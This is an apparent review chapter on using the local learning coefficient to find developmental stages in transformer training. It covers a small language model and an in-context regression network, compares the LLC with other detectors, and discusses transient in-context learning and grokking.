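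The estimates change less per step as training goes on, and using log time corrects for this. Step 6 requires a local minimum because otherwise several neighboring checkpoints on one flat stretch could all count as boundaries.

The result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether time is on a log or linear scale. Once these four are set, the procedure needs no further human judgment.

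Storing thousands of checkpoints of a large network takes a lot of space. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a method that needs less storage, for small networks. The first training run records only summary numbers and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the weights every 100 steps. A fixed rule then picks the interesting steps, and an exact repeat of the run saves the weights only at those steps, using the hashes to confirm that the two runs match. The same method would let researchers add checkpoints around a suspected boundary after training has ended.

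### An example with five checkpoints

In an invented example, the LLC estimates are 20, 30, 31, 45 and 40 at steps 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. The step count doubles each time, so all four intervals have the same length in log time.

| Steps | Estimates | Slope per doubling | Slope per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 1,000 | 20 to 30 | +10 | +20 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 30 to 31 | +1 | +1 |
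| 2,000 to 4,000 | 31 to 45 | +14 | +7 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 45 to 40 | −5 | −1.25 |

The slope changes sign around step 4,000, so the estimate peaks nearby and the procedure marks a boundary. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000 the estimate keeps rising, but much more slowly than before or after. With a tolerance of 2 per doubling, this slow stretch counts as a boundary and the run has three stages, compared with two stages at a tolerance of 0.5.

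Switching from log time to plain time can't move the peak if the fitted curve stays the same. By the chain rule, the slope against log t equals t times the slope against t. Since t is positive, the two slopes are zero at the same points. Refitting the Gaussian process in plain time, however, could change the curve.

Switching from plain time to log time multiplies the slope by t, which can move the boundary at a near-plateau by shifting the point where the slope is smallest. Suppose the estimate rises most slowly at step 1,500, at 0.75 per thousand steps, and the rate increases quadratically on either side to 1.5 per thousand steps at steps 1,000 and 2,000. The total rise over the interval is then 1, as in the table. The boundary is at step 1,500 in plain time and step 1,408 in log time. The choice of time axis also affects which slopes pass the tolerance. The last interval's slope is 36%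 of the steepest slope in log time but only 6% in plain time, so a lull during that decline might pass the tolerance only in plain time.

Smoothing can even turn a near-plateau into a peak and a dip. A natural cubic spline (a standard smooth curve through points) fitted to these five estimates in log time rises to 30.2 near step 1,110, then dips to 29.6 near step 1,550. Its slope is exactly zero at both points, so the procedure marks two boundaries at any tolerance, although the estimates never fell there. More smoothing would remove the dip. A zero slope is therefore good evidence of a boundary only if the rise or fall around it is large compared with the noise.

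### Boundaries in the two transformers

The procedure found four boundaries in each network, and so five stages.

| Network | Stage (steps) | Change in test loss | Change in estimated LLC | Boundary at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | near-plateau |
| Language | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | peak |
| Language | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | valley |
| Language | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | near-plateau |
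| Language | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | end of training |
| Regression | 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | near-plateau |
| Regression | 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | peak |
| Regression | 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | near-plateau |
| Regression | 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | valley |
| Regression | 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | end of training |

The last column follows from whether the estimate rises or falls on each side of a boundary. If it changes in the same direction on both sides, the boundary is a near-plateau and normally depends on the tolerance. Four of the eight boundaries are of this kind.

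In the first version, Hoogland and colleagues tried a looser tolerance on the regression network. This added near-plateaus at 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000 steps, which would make nine stages instead of five. So the number of stages depends partly on the chosen tolerance.

Some stages are identified from small changes in the estimate. In the language model, it falls by only 1.57 between steps 6,500 and 8,500, after rising by a total of 48.9. The main reason to take this drop seriously is that it recurs in other training runs. Hoogland and colleagues trained each network with five random seeds and found similar stages every time. All five language runs had the first four stages, but in three of them the last stage split further. The researchers draw no conclusions about late subdivisions because the estimates are noisy there. In the regression runs, the boundaries came in the same order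 but at slightly different steps.

A one-layer language model's behavior changed at step 900 in much the same way as the two-layer model's. But this was its second boundary instead of its first, because its estimated LLC had already peaked and started falling around step 400. Matching the two models' stages by number would therefore have been a mistake. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate why the one-layer model had the earlier boundary.

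### Sampler settings and cost

| Setting | Language model | Regression network |
|---|---|---|
| nβ | 21.7 | 66.7 |
| Localization strength (γ) | 100 | 66.7 |
| Step size | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Batch size | 100 | 1,024 |
| Chains | 20 | 10 |
| Steps per chain | 200 | 5,000, with the first 1,000 as burn-in |

The values of nβ are far below those given by the original recipe, n/log n. For the language model, with 5 million training sequences, that recipe would give about 324,000, which would require tiny steps and very long chains. Hoogland and colleagues replaced n with the batch size of 100, which gives 21.7. For the regression network, they swept over sampler settings at the final checkpoint and then checked the chosen settings at some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can make the sampler diverge near the beginning.

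Such a low nβ lets the sampler reach points where the loss is much higher than at the checkpoint. Over the whole language run the estimate rose by 57.7, which at nβ = 21.7 corresponds to an extra loss of about 2.7 during sampling. Training lowered the loss by only about 4.5 in total. The pull toward the checkpoint is also strong enough that, in the language model, a quadratic direction needs a curvature of γ/(nβ), or 4.6, to contribute even half its true value to the estimate. So these boundaries mark changes in how the loss behaves over a fairly wide neighborhood, far from the limit in which the theory defines the LLC.

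Estimating the curve for the two-layer language model took about 200 hours on an A100 GPU, while training the model took about 6. This gap is roughly what the step counts would predict, since the sampler takes 2 million steps (500 checkpoints, with 20 chains of 200 steps each) and training takes 50,000. Hoogland and colleagues used fewer chains for the additional seeds, which reduced the time to about 2 TPU hours per run. The regression network took up to 72 CPU hours per run.

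### Test loss and curvature as detectors

Tracking the test loss takes almost no compute, and in the regression network it clearly shows the boundaries at 1,000 and 40,000 steps. It doesn't show the two later boundaries, and the language model's loss has no clear plateaus. As Murfet argued, a smooth loss can hide abrupt changes in a network that learns many things at once. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, a transition large enough to affect overall performance appears as a peak in the slope of the loss, but most transitions are too small. The absence of a peak is therefore not evidence that nothing changed.

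A network can learn a lot while its loss stays flat. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks where the loss stays level for a long time and then drops. During the plateau, the networks often built an interpretable partial solution. Their internal representations of different tokens also became nearly parallel. The estimated LLC can also miss changes, and Hoogland and colleagues expect it to show only large ones.

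Hoogland and colleagues also compared the LLC with the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian in the regression network. These statistics missed three of the four boundaries according to the published paper, and two according to the first version. Curvature and the estimated LLC rose together until about step 20,000. Curvature then began to fall, while the estimate kept rising until step 40,000. Around step 120,000, near the third boundary, curvature rose again while the estimate kept falling. The researchers attribute these differences to the steepest directions, which dominate the Hessian statistics and obscure finer changes in degeneracy.

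The two versions give different counts, so deciding which turning points match a boundary probably took some judgment. The comparison also uses the LLC's own boundaries as the standard, so the Hessian could at best have tied. The comparison is good evidence that the two measures carry different information. To decide which one finds real changes more reliably, researchers would need independent evidence of when those changes happened.

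Some transitions do show up in curvature. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, presented at ICML in 2026, follows a transformer as it learns to predict line breaks. In that network, the transition came with a temporary direction of negative curvature, as expected when training leaves a saddle point (a critical point from which some directions lead downhill). Starting with smaller weights slowed the transition.

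Older work mostly found a single division between early and late training. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reviews several examples. In one, the largest Hessian eigenvalue grew steadily and then leveled off. In another, temporarily corrupting the training data early in training did permanent damage, but the network could recover from later corruption. These methods divide training more coarsely than the LLC procedure does.

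### Following the network's outputs

The first version of the paper paired the LLC with a second detector, which the published version leaves out. Hoogland and colleagues recorded each checkpoint's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, so that training became a path through a space with one dimension per output. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to project this path onto the three directions in which it varied most, and plotted the projected path against each pair of directions. They looked for steps at which every plot showed either a sharp point or a stretch where the curve seemed to circle a fixed center. If the centers from the plots were consistent with a single point in the three-dimensional space, they called that point a form.

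| Network | LLC boundary (step) | Nearest form (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 900 | none |
| Language | 6,500 | 7,000 |
| Language | 8,500 | none |
| Language | 17,000 | 17,700 |
| Regression | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Regression | 40,000 | 34,500 |
| Regression | 126,000 | 106,100 |
| Regression | 320,000 | none |

Another form, at step 168,900 in the regression network, is far from any stage boundary. Hoogland and colleagues thought it might indicate a substage, because the looser tolerance had added a near-plateau at step 220,000.

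The two matches in the language model are close, but those in the regression network are much looser, and there was no fixed limit on how far apart a form and a boundary could be. PCA also tends to produce smooth, curved paths from random walks. The first three components explain about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variation in a random walk in many dimensions, and they explained 56%, 15% and 7% in the language run. This similarity doesn't mean that the training path was random, but one would need to know how many apparent forms a random walk produces before counting the matches as independent support.

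Researchers still use trajectory analysis. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) applied PCA to several training runs at once. They found networks that first moved toward a general solution and then turned toward one specialized to their training tasks.

### Hidden states, change points and progress measures

A hidden Markov model assumes that a sequence of measurements comes from a system that switches between a few unobserved states. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) computes a few statistics from the weights at each checkpoint, fits a hidden Markov model to runs with different seeds, and assigns each checkpoint to a state. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses the same approach with 14 statistics to compare language models trained on data in different orders. After trying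 a range of numbers, it uses five states and keeps the fitted states fixed so that the runs are comparable.

The states of a hidden Markov model tend to group checkpoints with similar statistics, so their boundaries fall where the statistics change quickly. The LLC procedure instead puts boundaries where the LLC curve is flat. With the five invented estimates, a hidden Markov model might put 30 and 31 in one state and 45 and 40 in another. Its boundary would then lie between steps 2,000 and 4,000, in the middle of an LLC stage. Finding five hidden states and five LLC stages therefore doesn't show that the two methods agree.

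CUSUM, a common method for change-point detection, adds up deviations from a baseline and reports a change when the running total crosses a threshold. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies CUSUM and a related software package to a language model's preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences, measured at unevenly spaced checkpoints between steps 100 and 30,800. The detected checkpoint is an estimate of when the model started to distinguish the two.

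That preference is an example of a progress measure, a score designed for one ability. Such scores can show changes that the total loss hides, and they usually take far less compute than estimating the LLC, but someone has to know what to look for. Estimating the LLC doesn't require that knowledge, which is the best argument for spending the extra compute, although the estimate doesn't show what has changed. Even a good progress measure needs a careful rule for dating a transition. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, some runs fell back below the threshold of 0.95 long after they had passed it. The paper therefore counts only the first crossing, because otherwise some late checkpoints would appear to come from before the transition.

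*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) proposes a detector that doesn't require choosing an ability to measure. During training, it sorts a set of singular values by size and finds the largest gap, measured as the ratio between neighboring values. It counts a transition when that gap closes and another becomes the largest. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, the largest gap moved from the third position to the second at step 17,800, when the training data switched from one collection of web text to another. The switch is a useful test because the researchers knew when it would happen. It is less clear how well the method finds changes that arise when the data stays the same.

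### Telling a real boundary from an artifact

Any search for flat spots in a noisy curve will find some by chance. The table lists checks that would help and shows whether Hoogland and colleagues published each one for their two transformers in either version of the paper.

| Check | What a real boundary should do | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| Train with other seeds | Reappear in the same order | Yes, five runs per network |
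| Repeat the sampling with other seeds | Stay in place | Partly; the overall shape of the curve stayed the same |
| Use more or fewer checkpoints | Move by no more than the spacing | No |
| Change the smoothing | Survive a range of settings | No |
| Change the tolerance | Survive a stricter one | Partly; they tried a looser one on the regression network |
| Run the procedure on null curves | Stand out from what noise alone produces | No |
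| Compare with other measurements | Coincide with a change in behavior or structure | Yes, for most stages |

A null curve is a simulated curve with no plateaus and realistic noise. Repeating the regression estimates with different sampling seeds gave a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. Suppose the true LLC rises by 5 between consecutive checkpoints, and each estimate has an independent error with that standard deviation. Then about one comparison in five would falsely show a fall. Smoothing and the shared seed make false reversals rarer, but only a simulation of the full procedure on null curves would show how rare. This matters for the regression network's last stage, where the LLC rises by only 3.56 in total. The stage recurs across training seeds, so it is unlikely to be pure noise.

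Standard change-point methods did badly in a comparable test. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tested three detection methods on a range of signals from networks whose internal representations sometimes got worse at known times during training. It set the alarm thresholds on separate control runs. Even the best combinations of method and signal, picked with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the onset in only 9 of 26 declines, and they also raised alarms in some runs without a decline.

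Agreement between training seeds rules out chance, but not a cause that all the runs share, such as the learning rate schedule. In the regression network, the learning rate rose until step 250,000 and then fell, while the estimated LLC fell from step 40,000 to step 320,000 and then rose slightly. Lau and colleagues had found that image networks trained at higher learning rates end up with lower LLC estimates, so the schedule could explain part of the regression curve. However, Hoogland and colleagues also found that many weights shrank toward zero while the LLC estimate was falling, which could lower the LLC by itself. Training the same network at a constant learning rate would help separate the two explanations. The language model was trained at a constant learning rate, so its boundaries don't have this problem.

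Independent measurements are the most convincing check on a stage boundary, but their strength as evidence depends on when researchers choose them. Hoogland and colleagues located the boundaries first and then searched for changes in behavior and structure that coincided with them. A network changes in many ways during any long stretch of training, so a wide enough search will usually find something. Even so, they found no significant change in the last stage of either network. A stricter test would use some runs to settle the boundary procedure and the list of measurements, then apply both to new runs. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* takes this approach to choosing checkpoints, using a rule written down before the confirmatory runs began.

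## Finding out what changed in each stage

A stage boundary marks a time in training but doesn't show what the network learned before or after it. To find that out, researchers need separate measures of the network's behavior (its outputs) and its structure (its weights and internal activations). Hoogland and colleagues tracked a range of these measures in their two transformers and compared the changes with the stages they had already located.

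Other researchers had already studied in-context learning in similar networks. The language model has two layers with eight attention heads each, and no feedforward layers, which transform each position separately. Researchers at Anthropic had found induction heads in networks of this design. The language model's vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so it processes many words in pieces, such as L/in/ux. The regression network has two layers with four attention heads each, as well as feedforward layers. Each of its tasks is a random vector t with four coordinates, and y is the dot product of t and x plus noise with variance 0.125.

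### The language model

| Measure | Definition | When it changed (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram score | Cross-entropy between the network's predictions and the training-data frequencies of the tokens that follow the current one | Lowest around 900 |
| Positional ablation | Test loss after setting the positional embedding to zero | Rises above the normal loss from about 900 |
| n-gram score | Loss at position n of ordinary text, divided by the loss on the last token of 1,000 common n-token sequences | Improves from 900 to 6,500 for n = 3 and 4 |
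| K-composition score | Overlap between what a first-layer head writes and what a second-layer head uses to choose where to attend | Rises from about 900 for the later induction heads |
| Previous-token score | Attention from the last token of a random sequence to the one before it | Rises from 6,500 to 17,000 |
| Prefix-matching score | Attention from a repeated token back to its earlier occurrence | Rises from 8,500 to 17,000 |
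| In-context learning score | Loss on the 500th token minus loss on the 50th | Falls from 8,500 to 17,000 |

By step 900, the network had mostly learned which tokens tend to follow which. Even a perfect bigram predictor has some cross-entropy, because many tokens can follow any given one, and the network came within 0.3 nats (units of the natural logarithm) of this minimum. This means that it gave the next token about 74% of the probability that the bigram frequencies give it, taken as a geometric mean. The small vocabulary may have made this plateau more prominent, since individual bigrams become rarer as the vocabulary grows.

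Between steps 900 and 6,500, the network learned common sequences of three and four tokens. The n-gram score compares the loss on these sequences with the loss on ordinary text, to distinguish learning them from a general improvement in using context. Predicting from several earlier tokens also requires information about their order, which comes from the positional embedding, a learned vector for each position. Removing these vectors made almost no difference before step 900 but raised the loss afterwards. By step 6,400, a single direction accounted for 94.2% of the variation among them, so the positions lay roughly along a line. This would make it easier for one head to attend to several recent tokens.

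The induction circuit formed next. If A is followed by B and then appears again later in a sequence, this circuit raises the probability of B. A previous-token head in the first layer adds to B's position the information that A came before it, and an induction head in the second layer uses this information to find B from the second A. Two first-layer heads became previous-token heads between steps 6,500 and 17,000, and two second-layer heads became induction heads in the second part of that period. The network then got better at completing a name such as D/urs/ley after seeing it once. The paper's appendix defines the prefix-matching score as attention to the earlier A, but an induction head should attend to B, so this is probably a wording error.

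Previous-token heads have good reason to form first, because induction heads depend on them. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) removed both previous-token heads from a trained model with 127 million parameters, and an induction head's score dropped from 0.70 to 0.01. This dependence doesn't explain why an LLC boundary should separate the two developments, which overlap in the small language model. The circuit also started to form much earlier, near step 900, when the future induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads. At that point, neither the attention patterns nor the outputs showed any sign of the circuit.

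### The regression network

The average task is zero, so a network that ignores the earlier pairs does best by predicting zero for every x. Shortly after the first boundary, at step 1,000, the network's mean squared prediction reached a minimum of 0.1, compared with an average y² of 4.125. Hoogland and colleagues also trained networks on finite sets of tasks, whose average is not exactly zero. Those networks' predictions were closer to the average task's predictions than to zero, so they had learned the best guess available without context. The language model's bigram stage is similar, because bigrams give the best prediction from the current token alone.

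In-context learning appeared between steps 1,000 and 40,000. Four noise-free pairs are normally enough to determine a task with four coordinates. The drop in loss from the first to the fourth example therefore measures how well the network locates the task, and the further drop from the fourth to the eighth measures how well it refines its estimate. At first, predictions for early examples improved, while those for later examples temporarily got worse. The refinement score leveled off around step 23,000, but the score for locating the task kept improving throughout the run.

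From step 40,000 to step 320,000, the test loss continued to fall slightly, but the network became worse at handling unusually large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues tested this by drawing x from wider distributions, whose width is set by a gain parameter that equals 1 in training. Over these steps, performance got worse at gains above about 3 but kept improving on unusually large task vectors.

Over the same period, many of the layer-normalization weights collapsed to nearly zero. Layer normalization rescales the activations at each position to a standard mean and variance, then multiplies each of the 64 dimensions by a learned weight. The collapse was strongest just before the output, where the network ended up computing its prediction from a handful of dimensions. After step 126,000, it spread to earlier layers, especially the normalization before the first attention layer. Training included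 no weight decay or other explicit penalty that would push these weights toward zero.

### How well the changes match the boundaries

Eight of the ten stages coincide with at least one clear change, and the exceptions are the last stage of each run. In the language model's last stage, the test loss still fell by 0.34, compared with 0.18 between steps 6,500 and 8,500, so the network was still learning something that the paper's measures didn't capture.

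Changes in the regression network's behavior only partly line up with the stage boundaries. Its performance on large inputs changed direction around steps 1,000, 4,000, 23,000, 75,000 to 80,000, and 130,000. The first and last of these are close to LLC boundaries, but none is near the boundary at 40,000. The changes around 23,000 and 80,000 match extra near-plateaus that appeared when the researchers loosened the tolerance. These may be real substages, as Hoogland and colleagues suggest, but with an adjustable tolerance and a wide range of gains to examine, some matches would probably appear by chance.

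The choice of measures also limits what the match can show. Hoogland and colleagues knew what to test for because earlier work had shown that small language models learn bigrams and induction heads. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, the post that accompanied the first version of their paper, said that researchers could discover the stages in "a model- and data-agnostic way". That fairly describes how they located the boundaries, but they interpreted the stages using measures designed for each network.

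All of this evidence is correlational, and the published paper calls it "suggestive". Establishing a causal link would require an intervention, such as fixing the normalization weights at 1 throughout training and checking whether the estimated LLC still falls.

### Stages in which the LLC falls

The estimated LLC fell in three of the ten stages, whereas the jumps predicted by the free energy formula always raise it, because a simpler solution with the same loss would have held more of the posterior from the start. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that differences between Bayesian inference and gradient-based training may explain the drops. SGD might reach a complex solution first because the local slope leads there, and only later drift to a simpler one. They describe a full theoretical account as an open problem.

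They conjecture that the weight collapse explains part of the fall in the regression network's LLC. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose a normalization weight s multiplies an activation that then feeds n other weights v₁ to vₙ, and only the products s·vⱼ affect the output. If the best products are not zero, the loss rises quadratically in n directions, which contribute n/2 to the LLC. If the best products are all zero, the loss is proportional to s²(v₁² + … + vₙ²), which contributes only 1/2.

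At the final readout, only one output counts, so n = 1 and the contribution is 1/2 whether or not the normalization weight is zero. A collapse there can lower the theoretical LLC only by making earlier weights irrelevant. Before the first attention layer, each normalization weight feeds 192 other weights, so a single exact zero could lower the theoretical LLC by up to 95.5. The estimated LLC fell by only 56.4 over the two stages combined. The actual effect is therefore much less clear-cut than in this calculation, probably because many of those directions already had little effect and because the weights only approach zero. Hoogland and colleagues note that their arguments strictly require a complete collapse.

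Carroll and colleagues saw a similar downturn in all their regression transformers, which they trained on different numbers of tasks. They suggest that the collapse of the weights could make further development difficult. If so, training might have a critical period in which the network can still reorganize, after which it mostly can't.

The fall in the language model is smaller and harder to explain. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it may be related to interactions between heads. However, the estimate for their one-layer model also fell, between steps 400 and 900. That model has no second layer in which to build this induction circuit, so the circuit's formation can't have caused both falls. In both models, the fall came just before a bump in the loss.

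A transformer that sorts lists provides a clearer example. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer network with two attention heads to sort ten numbers between 0 and 50. During the first hundred steps, the loss fell rapidly and the estimated LLC rose. Both then leveled off while the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, the heads divided the numbers between them, and the estimated LLC fell. The total rank of the matrices that control where the heads attend and what they copy also fell, which supports the idea that the new solution is simpler. The estimated LLC fell even without weight decay, so this kind of simplification does not require an explicit penalty on large weights.

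Dividing the numbers between the heads also lowered the loss on lists like those in the training data. The new solution was therefore better on both terms of the free energy formula, so the posterior would not have favored the overlapping heads first. The loss did not fall on lists whose numbers were closer together. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained on such lists instead, one head eventually stopped copying numbers and began to suppress the other head's copying. How the network simplified depended on the spacing of the numbers in its training data.

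### Finding a similar order without the LLC

Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, derived a sequence of stages from the statistics of the training data. The data come from an artificial grammar with three levels of rules and eight symbols at each level. Every symbol expands into two or three symbols at the next level, and the symbols at the bottom are the tokens of a sentence. The transformers had to predict the last token. Parley tested them on sentences where every expansion has three parts, so each sentence is 27 tokens long.

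The first plateau corresponds to predicting from the previous two tokens. On average, two of the eight tokens can complete a three-part rule, which would give a loss of log 2, or 0.69. But the network can't yet distinguish a three-part rule from a two-part rule that happens to follow a suitable token, and this ambiguity adds 0.75 log 2, or 0.52. Parley's formulas give these losses for the successive stages:

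| Information the network uses | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| None (all eight tokens equally likely) | 2.08 |
| Previous two tokens | 1.21 |
| Previous two tokens, knowing that the last three share a rule | 0.69 |
| Two levels of the grammar | 0.35 |
| All three levels | 0.26 |

The test loss leveled off near the predicted values. Parley then trained linear classifiers (probes) to recover the grammar's hidden symbols from the network's activations. As the loss reached each later plateau, the probes could recover the hidden symbol the network needed to reach it. This is stronger evidence for an interpretation than a match found by searching, because the theory predicts in advance which symbol should become readable. The theory doesn't predict how long each stage lasts. The clear plateaus may also depend on the setup, since the network trains on only one token per sentence and the grammar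 gives well-separated strengths to the correlations the network has to learn.

The early stages seen in the small language model appear in the same order in much larger ones. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analyzed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. It compared each model's word probabilities with n-gram probabilities for n from 1 to 5. The correlation peaked first for single-word frequencies, then for pairs, and later for longer sequences. The order was the same in transformers and in two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, so it probably depends more on the statistics of language than on attention heads.

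The timing of a stage can also be explained without the LLC. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) traces a plateau in a simplified transformer's training to a feedback loop. Attention starts out spread evenly over the sequence, so the feedforward weights receive only a weak signal from the relevant token and learn slowly. As these weights improve, they strengthen the signal for attention to focus on that token, and this focus speeds up their learning. The plateau gets longer as the sequence length and the dimension of the data increase.

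A progression from simple to complex predictions therefore can't by itself support the SLT account, because the strength of correlations in the data predicts much the same order. The LLC is more useful when the loss reveals little and nobody has derived the stages in advance. The best example is the regression network after step 40,000, when its test loss improved by only 0.12 over the next 280,000 steps but its estimated LLC fell substantially. That fall suggested a large change in the network, which turned out to include collapsing weights and worse performance on large inputs. A measure that takes less compute might have revealed the same change. Hoogland and colleagues plotted the overall size of the weights alongside the LLC, but they don't report whether it would have marked the same stage boundaries.

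## Testing whether the accuracy and complexity trade-off explains transitions

Explaining a transition after training is easier than predicting it. To predict one, researchers would use the losses and LLCs of two solutions to work out which one the network will move to, and when. For the posterior, the free energy formula predicts a switch when n/log n equals the LLC gap divided by the loss gap. For a training run, researchers usually can't measure a solution's LLC until some network has reached it, and nobody knows how to convert training steps into n. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the evidence for the LLC as largely retrospective and notes that nobody has yet demonstrated predicting a transition before it occurs.

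Researchers can still vary a condition of training, work out from the formula how the transitions should change, and compare.

### Transient in-context learning

Some transformers learn to solve new tasks from examples in their input, then lose this ability later in training as they come to rely on memorized tasks. Memorizing fits the training data better, so we would expect transformers to end up doing it, but it is harder to explain why they learn a less accurate general solution first.

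Carroll and colleagues studied this with in-context linear regression, using transformers with 2.65 million weights. Each task is a vector with eight coordinates, and each input contains 16 pairs. The training tasks come from a fixed list of M tasks, with M between 1 and 32,768, and one further network sees unlimited new tasks. There are two competing solutions:

- Ridge regression assumes that the task could be any draw from a bell curve, so it also works on tasks outside the list.
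- The memorizing solution, called dMMSE, assumes that the task is on the list. It averages the M tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples so far. No other predictor has a lower expected loss on the training distribution.

As M grows, the two solutions make increasingly similar predictions, so the loss gap shrinks. Memorizing more tasks should also take more complexity. Carroll and colleagues therefore expected three patterns:

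| Number of tasks | Memorizing compared with ridge | Expected path | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | much lower loss, lower LLC | straight to memorizing | M up to 4, with a partial detour at 6 and 8 |
| Intermediate | lower loss, higher LLC | toward ridge, then to memorizing | M from 16 to 128 |
| High | slightly lower loss, much higher LLC | to ridge, staying there through the end of training | M of 362 and above |

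Networks with 182 or 256 tasks ended up in between. As expected, networks also turned away from ridge later as M increased. Loss on new tasks was lowest at step 2,570 for M = 16, step 9,200 for M = 64 and step 14,700 for M = 128.

Other researchers had already reported both the detour and the threshold above which networks stay at ridge, so the theory was explaining known behavior. The LLC estimates were a better test because the explanation would have failed if the memorizing networks in the intermediate range had shown lower LLCs than ridge. Instead, their estimated LLC rose with M and passed ridge's at about the point where the detours began. The ridge value came from the network trained on unlimited tasks, so this compares separately trained networks, not two solutions within one run.

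The results differ from the theory in two ways. The estimated LLC of the memorizing networks stopped rising above M = 32, perhaps because these networks only approximate the memorizing solution. The theory also implies that the memorizing solution should eventually replace ridge at every finite M, but above the threshold the networks never left ridge. Carroll and colleagues consider four explanations without settling on one: limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to reorganize, and a difference between SGD and Bayesian learning. Any of these could explain the result even if the theory is right, so a network that stays at ridge is at most weak evidence against it.

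The estimated LLC curves over training were also less clear than the final values. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the estimated LLC spiked near the point where the model turned away from ridge. For larger intermediate values, it showed no clear jump, possibly because the LLC's general decline late in training hid one.

By a rough calculation, the formula predicts the timing badly if we set n to the number of training sequences seen. At M = 64, the turn came after about 9.4 million sequences, where n/log n is 587,000. Ridge needs about eight examples to identify a task, while the memorizing solution can usually pick it out of 64 after two or three, so their average squared errors differ by more than 1. For the formula to match this timing, the LLC gap would have to exceed 587,000. At the sampler's nβ of 30, an estimate that large would require the loss to rise by nearly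 20,000. Carroll and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance to Bayesian learning, and this calculation suggests they are right not to claim more.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, came closer to a forecast without using the LLC or the network's weights. They modeled the network's output as a weighted average of a memorizing and a generalizing predictor. Each predictor's share of the average depended on its loss and complexity, and the model assumed that loss falls as a power law with more data. They fitted three free parameters under some training conditions and then very accurately predicted the outputs of transformers under others. This is evidence for a trade-off between loss and complexity, but not for the LLC in particular as the measure of complexity.

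Their model also predicts that the time a network takes to switch to memorizing grows faster than proportionally with the number of tasks. In Carroll and colleagues' runs, an eightfold increase in tasks, from 16 to 128, multiplied the time of the turn by only 5.7. The two results needn't conflict, because the turn marks when a network starts to leave ridge, not when it finishes switching.

Comparing two solutions as separate regions of weight space may also leave out part of the mechanism, because a difference in free energy can't represent how one solution's development speeds up the other's. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that in-context learning shares parts of its circuits with the strategy that later replaces it. In their setup, in-context learning emerged quickly only because the replacement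 was slowly developing at the same time.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, performs poorly on other data for a long time, and then abruptly generalizes. The standard example is modular addition, where the network learns to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing the sum by a prime p.

The trade-off that accounts for transient ridge doesn't account for grokking. The memorizing and generalizing solutions both have almost zero training loss, so if the generalizing one has the lower LLC, the formula explains why the network ends up there but not why it memorizes first. Carroll and colleagues note that the smaller terms in the free energy could allow such a transition.

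*Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023) reports early LLC estimates made at a hackathon. A commenter couldn't tell from the LLC curve when generalization began, and suspected that the LLC was rising simply because the training loss was falling.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) partly answer this objection. They trained networks with one hidden layer of units that square their input. Over 100 runs with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, training accuracy leveled off almost immediately. The estimated LLC later peaked, then fell as accuracy on the remaining sums rose sharply. If the LLC had kept rising while the networks generalized, it would have counted against their account. The trace of the Hessian, which takes less compute, followed nearly the same curve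 until the end of grokking. Afterwards, the trace rose while the LLC kept falling.

They also derived formulas for the LLC of such networks. For a generalizing network with K hidden units, the predicted LLC is K(3p − 1)/2, and the final estimates grew linearly with both p and K. But the formulas give the generalizing solution the higher LLC, while the account needs it to have the lower one. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, they give 80,896 for generalizing and at most 27,136 for memorizing. These values aren't directly comparable, because the memorizing formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only output weights. A generalizing network could have a lower LLC than its formula gives if many of its hidden units were redundant, but to get below 27,136 it would have to use the equivalent of fewer than 344 of them. The evidence that generalizing solutions have the lower LLC therefore comes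 from the measured curves.

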